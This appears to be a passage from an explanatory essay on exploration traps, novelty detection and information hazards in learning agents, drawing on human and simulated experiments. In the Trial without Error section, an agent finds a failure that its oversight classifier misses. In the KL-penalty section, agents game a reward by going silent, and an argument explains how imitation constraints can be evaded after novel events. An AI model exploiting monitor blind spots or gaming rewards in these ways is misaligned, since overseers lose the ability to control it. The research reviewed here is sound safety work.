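Li and colleagues designed the framework for exploration. It makes explicit an idea behind algorithms such as Rmax, which encourages an agent to seek out unknown states because they may be good. An agent worried about traps would treat the same uncertainty as a reason to stay away. The learner can flag a lever's effect as unknown, but the agent still has to decide whether pulling it is worth the risk.

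A learner that must never be wrong may also have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a dive is safe only if every condition in some unknown subset of 40 conditions holds. A learner that is allowed mistakes can find the subset after making at most 41, by answering "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" about a million times. A diver would do better with the learner that makes mistakes, because its only mistakes are telling her to call off safe dives. She still needs someone to tell her afterwards that a dive would have been safe, or the learner can't improve.

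Risks that involve chance require even more evidence. To estimate an unknown probability to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, the method Li and colleagues describe calls for about 1.8 million observations. A run of 3,000 safe trials would already count against a risk of one in a thousand, since a risk that high would produce such a run only 5 per cent of the time. But someone other than the agent should carry out these trials, because any of them could trigger the trap.

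KWIK learning works only if the learner finds out the truth each time it answers "I don't know". In Heaven or Hell, nobody can tell it what lever b does, so it would correctly keep giving that answer forever. The truth must also be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose Dora and Eli are both instigators, but the learner's hypotheses allow only one. It sees a fight when both come in and another when Dora comes alone, so it concludes that Dora is the instigator. When Eli comes alone, it confidently predicts no fight, and it has no sign that its hypotheses are wrong until a fight breaks out.

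Giving the learner more kinds of hypothesis helps. Li and colleagues show how to combine several learners so that any disagreement between them also counts as "I don't know". In their example, one learner assumes that a number is the distance to some unknown point on a line, and another assumes that it follows a straight-line formula. The first two observations are 2 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 8. Each learner can fit both exactly, and would then make predictions without saying "I don't know". But for an input of 1, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3, so the combined learner says "I don't know". It says this at most three times, compared with twice for either learner alone. The extra hypotheses add few "I don't know" answers here because each kind is easy to learn. However, they protect the agent only from the kinds of surprise that somebody thought to include.

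### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing inputs that fall outside all of the learner's categories. Engineers might train a program on photographs of ten kinds of mushroom and want it to flag any photograph of an eleventh. This is difficult because the program has to learn it from the ten kinds alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 results on when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector as its training data grows, whichever of the possible unfamiliar inputs turn up.

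They prove that no algorithm can do this for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, unless the available detectors are trivial. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose a detector can measure only the width of a mushroom's cap, and a tenth of familiar mushrooms and half of unfamiliar ones have caps between 5 and 6 centimetres wide. The detector can tell the two groups apart at every other width, but it has to either accept or flag mushrooms in the shared range.

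| Share of mushrooms that are unfamiliar | Error rate if it accepts them | Error rate if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 5 per cent |

Which rule is better depends on how common unfamiliar mushrooms are. The learner can't find this out from the training photographs, because none of them shows an unfamiliar mushroom, and a million more photographs of the same ten kinds wouldn't help. As in Heaven or Hell, the learner gets identical evidence in two situations that call for different behaviour.

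Another common score is the probability that the detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the best ranking can still depend on where they overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable in general by this measure either.

Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, a standard design, Fang and colleagues prove that it does so if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a detector can in principle be trained on every familiar input and flag everything else. But even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions, far more than anyone could collect.

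Detection is more feasible when the familiar inputs can come from only finitely many distributions. It is then learnable, as measured by error, exactly when one rule can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and also on every set of unfamiliar inputs that might accompany them. The extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so 100 times as many examples cut it to about a tenth. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere, but that detection can work for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. For example, a detector trained on images of mushrooms could learn to flag X-rays.

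### Whether novelty is a sign of danger

Even a perfect novelty detector would flag many harmless things and miss some traps. Most new dishes and unfamiliar streets are harmless, while a fishing lure works because the fish mistakes it for something it has eaten many times. Familiarity is still some evidence of safety, because an agent that has met something 1,000 times and survived knows that it isn't often fatal. An agent that meets something new lacks that evidence, but novelty alone doesn't show that the thing is dangerous.

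An alarm's usefulness depends on how common traps are. Suppose one observation in 1,000 is a trap, and a detector flags 99 per cent of traps and 5 per cent of harmless observations. Out of 100,000 observations, it flags 99 of the 100 traps and 4,995 harmless observations, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. If its misses are independent, an agent that avoids every flagged observation escapes all 100 traps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. To give the agent a 99 per cent chance of escaping them all, the detector would have to flag 99.99 per cent of traps.

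An alarm can still be worth heeding when only about 2 per cent of the observations it flags (one in 51) are traps. Among unflagged observations, only about one in 95,000 is a trap. The agent should avoid flagged observations if the harm from a trap is more than about 50 times the gain from a harmless observation. Real traps will often be that harmful, since they deprive the agent of everything it could have had later. However, the 5 per cent of harmless observations that a novelty detector flags are the least familiar ones, which may be the ones the agent would learn most from.

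The 37 per cent is also only a rough guide, because a detector's misses are seldom independent. Suppose a detector catches all but one of 100 equally common kinds of trap, and each environment contains only one kind. The agent then has a 99 per cent chance of being in an environment where the detector catches every trap. But an adversary who discovers which kind the detector misses can use it every time, and the detector will then catch none of the traps.

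An agent that tries to predict where it will be out of distribution therefore also needs some idea of how common traps are in such places and whether anyone is setting them, because the detector can't provide either.

### Judging information before reading it

A rover can measure the ground near a crater before it reaches the edge, but an agent can't examine an information hazard in the same way. By the time it has read enough to recognise the harm, it has already learned the harmful information. It therefore has to flag a dangerous update from partial information, such as the source, the topic or the type of situation.

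Whether that is enough depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose the agent receives 80 sealed letters. It would gain 10 from reading each of 60 letters and lose 30 from reading each of the other 20, so reading them all would gain it nothing overall. Half the envelopes are labelled "engineering" and half "rivals' plans". If all 20 harmful letters are about rivals, the agent can read only the engineering letters and gain 400. Skipping only the harmful letters would gain it 600. But if each topic contains ten harmful letters, the topics are equally risky and the labels don't help.

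Good's argument implies that using the labels can't lower the agent's expected gain, provided that reading a label is free and harmless. A label can do harm if it reveals the damaging fact before the agent opens the envelope, as "your rival has committed to going straight" does. "The trillionth digit of pi" is a much safer label because it doesn't reveal whether the digit is odd or even. Mathematical questions often allow this kind of label, since the agent can usually state a question before working out the answer.

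A rule based only on the topic also prevents the sandbox from revealing that a digit is even by withholding it. If the sandbox withholds every digit of pi, the agent learns nothing about a digit from its absence. However, the agent also misses digits that it could have used in a quiz.

Someone who has already read the content can label it, as reviewers do when they put a spoiler warning above their discussion of a crime novel. Readers can rely on the warning because the reviewer has little reason to mislead them. A rival who wants the agent to learn of his threat does have a reason to mislead, and he can put the threat in an envelope marked "engineering". Against such a rival, the agent would do better to judge a letter by its source, if it can check who sent it.

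If no one labels the subjects, the agent has to find out for itself which ones are safe. It might notice that discoveries in some areas have usually been harmless, then explore those areas freely and be more careful elsewhere, such as when predicting what a rival will do. This may work well in practice if the agent notices the pattern before it rushes into a commitment. But it doesn't remove the regress about screening, because the agent still has to choose its categories before it knows what they contain.

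The agent would also be relying on another record of safety, which is incomplete because information hazards can do harm without leaving any trace. For example, when the trillionth digit of pi is odd, the stranger can walk past an agent that would have refused to pay her if it were even. The agent never learns that it missed out on $1,000, so it concludes that working out the digit was harmless. The newcomer to the mountain could ask how many climbers had set out, but the agent has no similar way to count the offers it never received.

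The record may also go out of date. As bargainers become more capable, they can find new ways to exploit what others know, so a subject that was safe to explore against weak opponents may not be safe against strong ones. The record should stay accurate longer for subjects such as the strength of steel, which doesn't depend on how capable the agent's rivals are.

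## Experiments with people and simulated learners

An agent that starts to avoid something stops learning about it, and if the thing was harmless, the agent may never find out. Psychologists have measured this effect in people, and computer scientists have tested learners in simulated worlds where some mistakes are very harmful.

### Learning about beans by eating them

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had students play a computer game called BeanFest. A player starts with 100 units of energy, loses one every turn and dies at zero. Each turn, the player sees a bean and can eat it or leave it. Good beans add 10 units and bad beans take 10 away, but the game reveals a bean's effect only if the player eats it. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles, and no simple rule such as "more speckles are worse" separates the good from the bad.

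In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times and earned five cents for every unit of energy they had left. They then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They were right about 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time for both.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether the gap arose because losses make a stronger impression than gains. About half the students also saw what a bean would have done when they turned it down. If losses were more memorable, these students should still have learned the bad beans better. They learned both kinds equally well, while the other students again learned the bad beans better. Both groups' answers matched the true values about equally well overall, so the missing information mainly affected which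 mistakes people made. Describing the game as winning points or as avoiding losses made no difference.

Two more experiments changed how willing students were to eat. In one, some students guided a cartoon animal through mazes towards food, while others helped it escape a predator, and each group was given a description of the bean game that matched its mazes. The first group ate 69 per cent of the beans and the second 56 per cent. In the other experiment, good beans added 10 and bad ones subtracted 2 for one group, while good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10 for the other. The first group ate 73 per cent of the beans and the second 63 per cent. In both experiments, the group that ate more had a smaller gap between its knowledge of good beans and its knowledge of bad ones.

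Some of this avoidance is sensible. If a good bean adds 2 and a bad one subtracts 10, a single bite raises the score on average only when the player is more than five-sixths sure that the bean is good. But a bite also provides information for later turns. Suppose that in the original game a bean will appear three times, and the player will eat it again only if the first bite is good. Trying it then gains 30 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, so it is worth trying whenever the chance that it is good exceeds one in four, and a player who requires better than even odds will avoid some beans worth trying.

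The students were also cautious in a way that missing information doesn't explain. In the first experiment, when a new bean was equally similar to a known good bean and a known bad one, they judged it bad about 61 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, even students who saw every bean's effect leaned the same way.

### A warning that nobody checks

In the fifth experiment, 75 students first read notes supposedly left by earlier players. They read either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad. This claim was true for some students and false for others.

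Students who wrongly believed that the beans were good ate them, lost energy and changed their minds. By the fourth time they met one, they avoided it as often as students who had received a correct warning. Most students who wrongly believed that the beans were bad left them alone through all 15 appearances, and this group later classified them far less accurately than any other. A minority ignored the warning and began to discover the truth. Among students for whom the beans really were good, those who ate more of them tended to be more accurate afterwards (a correlation of 0.89).

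The false warning worked much like a dogmatic prior, except that a single bite could show that it was false. The bite would usually have been worth the risk. A student who was 90 per cent sure of the warning, and knew that these beans would come up 15 times, had a 10 per cent chance of gaining 150 units and a 90 per cent chance of losing 10, for an average gain of 6.

An earlier version of the experiment used a milder note, and about half the students didn't act on it. False warnings lasted longer than false recommendations only among the students who acted on the note. So avoidance preserves a false belief only if the person trusts the belief enough to act on it.

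These were short games for university students with a few dollars at stake, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is in ordinary life. The same group later studied differences between people. In *BeanFest*, Fazio describes using the game to measure how much better a person learns bad things than good ones, and how heavily the person weighs a new object's resemblance to each.

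### The hot stove effect

In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named the general mechanism the hot stove effect. The name comes from a cat Mark Twain described, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

The effect is stronger when outcomes vary. Suppose a restaurant's fish is good six times in ten, and a good plate is worth 10 to a diner while a bad one is worth −10. The fish is worth ordering, since its average value is 2. She orders it until the bad plates outnumber the good ones, then never again. She has a two-thirds chance of giving it up at some point. If the fish were good only four times in ten, she would be certain to give it up. Diners who are too hopeful about bad fish therefore always stop ordering it eventually, but two out of three diners also give up good fish.

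If she were more patient and stopped only when bad plates outnumbered good ones by ten, she would give up the good fish less than 2 per cent of the time, but with bad fish she would lose 100 before she stopped. A BeanFest player starts with exactly that much energy, so being this patient makes sense only for someone who can survive the losses.

Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite long experience. They found that people also fall into one by paying attention to too few of an object's features. A learning trap isn't a trap in Kosoy's sense, because the learner can leave it at any time by trying the thing again. But where bad outcomes are survivable, caution can cause the kind of lasting loss it was meant to prevent. A learner who never tries the thing again loses a little at every opportunity, so her regret grows in proportion to time,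 as it would in a real trap.

### A person who blocks the mistakes

When a single mistake is unacceptable, someone else can stop the learner from making it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with agents learning three Atari video games. They declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, a table-tennis game. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the agent for trying it. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

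In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent had more ways to lose a life, the scheme cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still amounts to about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier failed more badly. It worked well until late in training, when the agent found a way of dying that raised its score and that the classifier didn't recognise. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an agent with no supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained classifier let through about a twentieth as many deaths. The agent tried many actions and repeated those that raised its score, which amounts to a search for the classifier's blind spots, even though the agent had no intention of fooling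 anyone.

Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that received large penalties for catastrophes but that nobody blocked after the first phase. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised agent, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. After the agent learned to avoid the danger, it rarely encountered catastrophes, and further training overwrote what it had learned. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

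Collecting examples to train a classifier takes longer when the agent is already careful, because it attempts fewer catastrophes. The classifier for Pong needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The new agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation, so collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. A careful agent might attempt one in 100,000, and collecting the same number would then take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a more varied game could take at least a year. They also chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which isn't possible with many real ones.

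In 2020, Cohen and colleagues ran a smaller test of Mentee, which decides when to ask a mentor for help. They put it in a 10-by-10 grid where some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. About a fifth of the cells held traps. Once Mentee entered a trap, it received a reward of −30 on every step from then on, so each step cancelled what a dispenser gave in 40 steps on average. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random.

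Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling), which explored until they fell into traps. It asked for help on about 7 per cent of its steps. Asking for help still lost Mentee some reward, because the wandering mentor led it away from dispensers and it was slow to return.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of Mentee's rule for when to ask its mentor. Its three rivals had no mentor, so they lacked knowledge that Mentee could get by asking. A better test would have included a rival that consulted the same mentor on a random 7 per cent of its steps.

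### Staying close to an imitation

Both of those designs predate today's language models, whose developers have often used a different safeguard. They first train a model to imitate people, then train it further by reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; published in conference proceedings in 2025) that this safeguard gives weak protection in situations the people never faced.

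The penalty usually depends on the KL divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the imitation takes it with probability β(a), the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) · log(π(a) / β(a)).

The divergence measures how much evidence the agent's behaviour gives, on average, that it came from the agent rather than the imitation. If the agent always does something that the imitation would do with a probability of about one in 22,000, the divergence is 10 units, called nats.

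A good imitator of a trusted person has to allow for actions it can't yet rule out. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

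Cohen and colleagues prove that new situations make this much worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the person and favours the shorter ones.

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened. For every model of the person, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
2. The twin's program needs only a little more code, to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. If that takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with at least a millionth of the original model's weight.
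3. As in a dogmatic prior, past data can't have changed the two models' relative weights, because they differ only after the event.

The imitator therefore always assigns a probability of about one in a million to the hypothesis that the person pursues the reward after the event. An agent that pursues the reward after the event diverges from the imitator by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over its whole life. Any larger divergence budget permits this behavior, however well the person behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe budget extremely slowly.

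They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model close to the leading systems of early 2024. The agent played a teacher in conversation with a student played by Mixtral, and a separate program rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitation that the agent had to stay close to, with a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

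With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence but couldn't maintain it as reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's ordinary teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent.

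When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word would therefore see a smaller number in longer conversations, even though the behaviour was as strange or stranger.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily push a simulated person into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. But silence isn't unprecedented, and it did no lasting harm because every conversation started afresh. The sample was also small. The researchers trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward.

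Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any model it still finds plausible assigns to it. Suppose one model gives "brake" a probability of 0.5 and "steer" 0.5, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator brakes with probability 0.3, steers with probability 0.5, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent that keeps its divergence from this imitator within a budget also keeps its divergence from the person within the same budget. They couldn't test this because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

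### Planning for the worst

An agent with nobody to ask or imitate can still plan for the worst of several models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments with such an agent. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has them, and otherwise keeps a set of models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

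In the main test, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which lever is better. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The published regrets imply that this chance was 1 per cent per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that was either right or badly wrong.

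| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The title is slightly overstated, because a Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well in risky worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent, whose advantage is that it didn't need that prior. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still suffered a catastrophe in 64.5 per cent of runs.

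In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved like a student who believes a false warning. Its regret of 39.6 means that it typically pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100. If the medians are a fair guide and more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky, its caution makes it do better on average than a Bayesian agent that expects safety. An agent that knew the actual percentage of risky worlds could use it as its prior.

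In another experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses between two levers and refuses to learn from the results. The first lever's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both on every pull. The agent always chooses the second lever, which guarantees it at least 0.4 on average, and it would keep doing so even if the first repeatedly paid better. The researchers consider this correct because an adversary could be making the first lever look attractive, but it is a poor policy if there is no adversary.

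The "trap bandit" in the main test contains no trap in Kosoy's sense. A loss of 1,000 is severe, but the agent can keep pulling the same levers afterwards. An action could remove later options only in decisions that unfold over several steps, which the researchers name as the next extension.

### Harm from the update itself

The harm in these experiments comes from acting, as when a student eats the bean, Mentee's rivals step into a trap, or the Bayesian agent pulls the lever. These designs can therefore test exploration traps and excessive caution, but none tests whether learning something true can leave an agent worse off when the act of finding it out is harmless.

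A few experiments come close to testing whether an observation can harm the agent that learns from it. In the second bean experiment, some students received free facts about beans they had refused, but beans can't respond to what a student knows. In the fifth, words alone did lasting damage, but they were false. The infra-Bayesian researchers also tested their agent against a predictor that fills a box according to the agent's policy, and the agent chose the best policy whether the predictor was accurate or nearly random. This predictor does respond to the agent, but the agent knew all the rules from the start and had nothing to learn, so no update could hurt it.

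A direct test could pay people to play Chicken under three conditions: neither driver sees the other's move, driver A sees driver B's move openly, or driver A sees it in secret. Theory predicts that A will do best with a secret view and worst with an open one. The experimenter could also let A pay to have the windscreen covered in front of B. This would show how well people recognise an information hazard before it harms them, measured by whether they pay and how many rounds they lose first.
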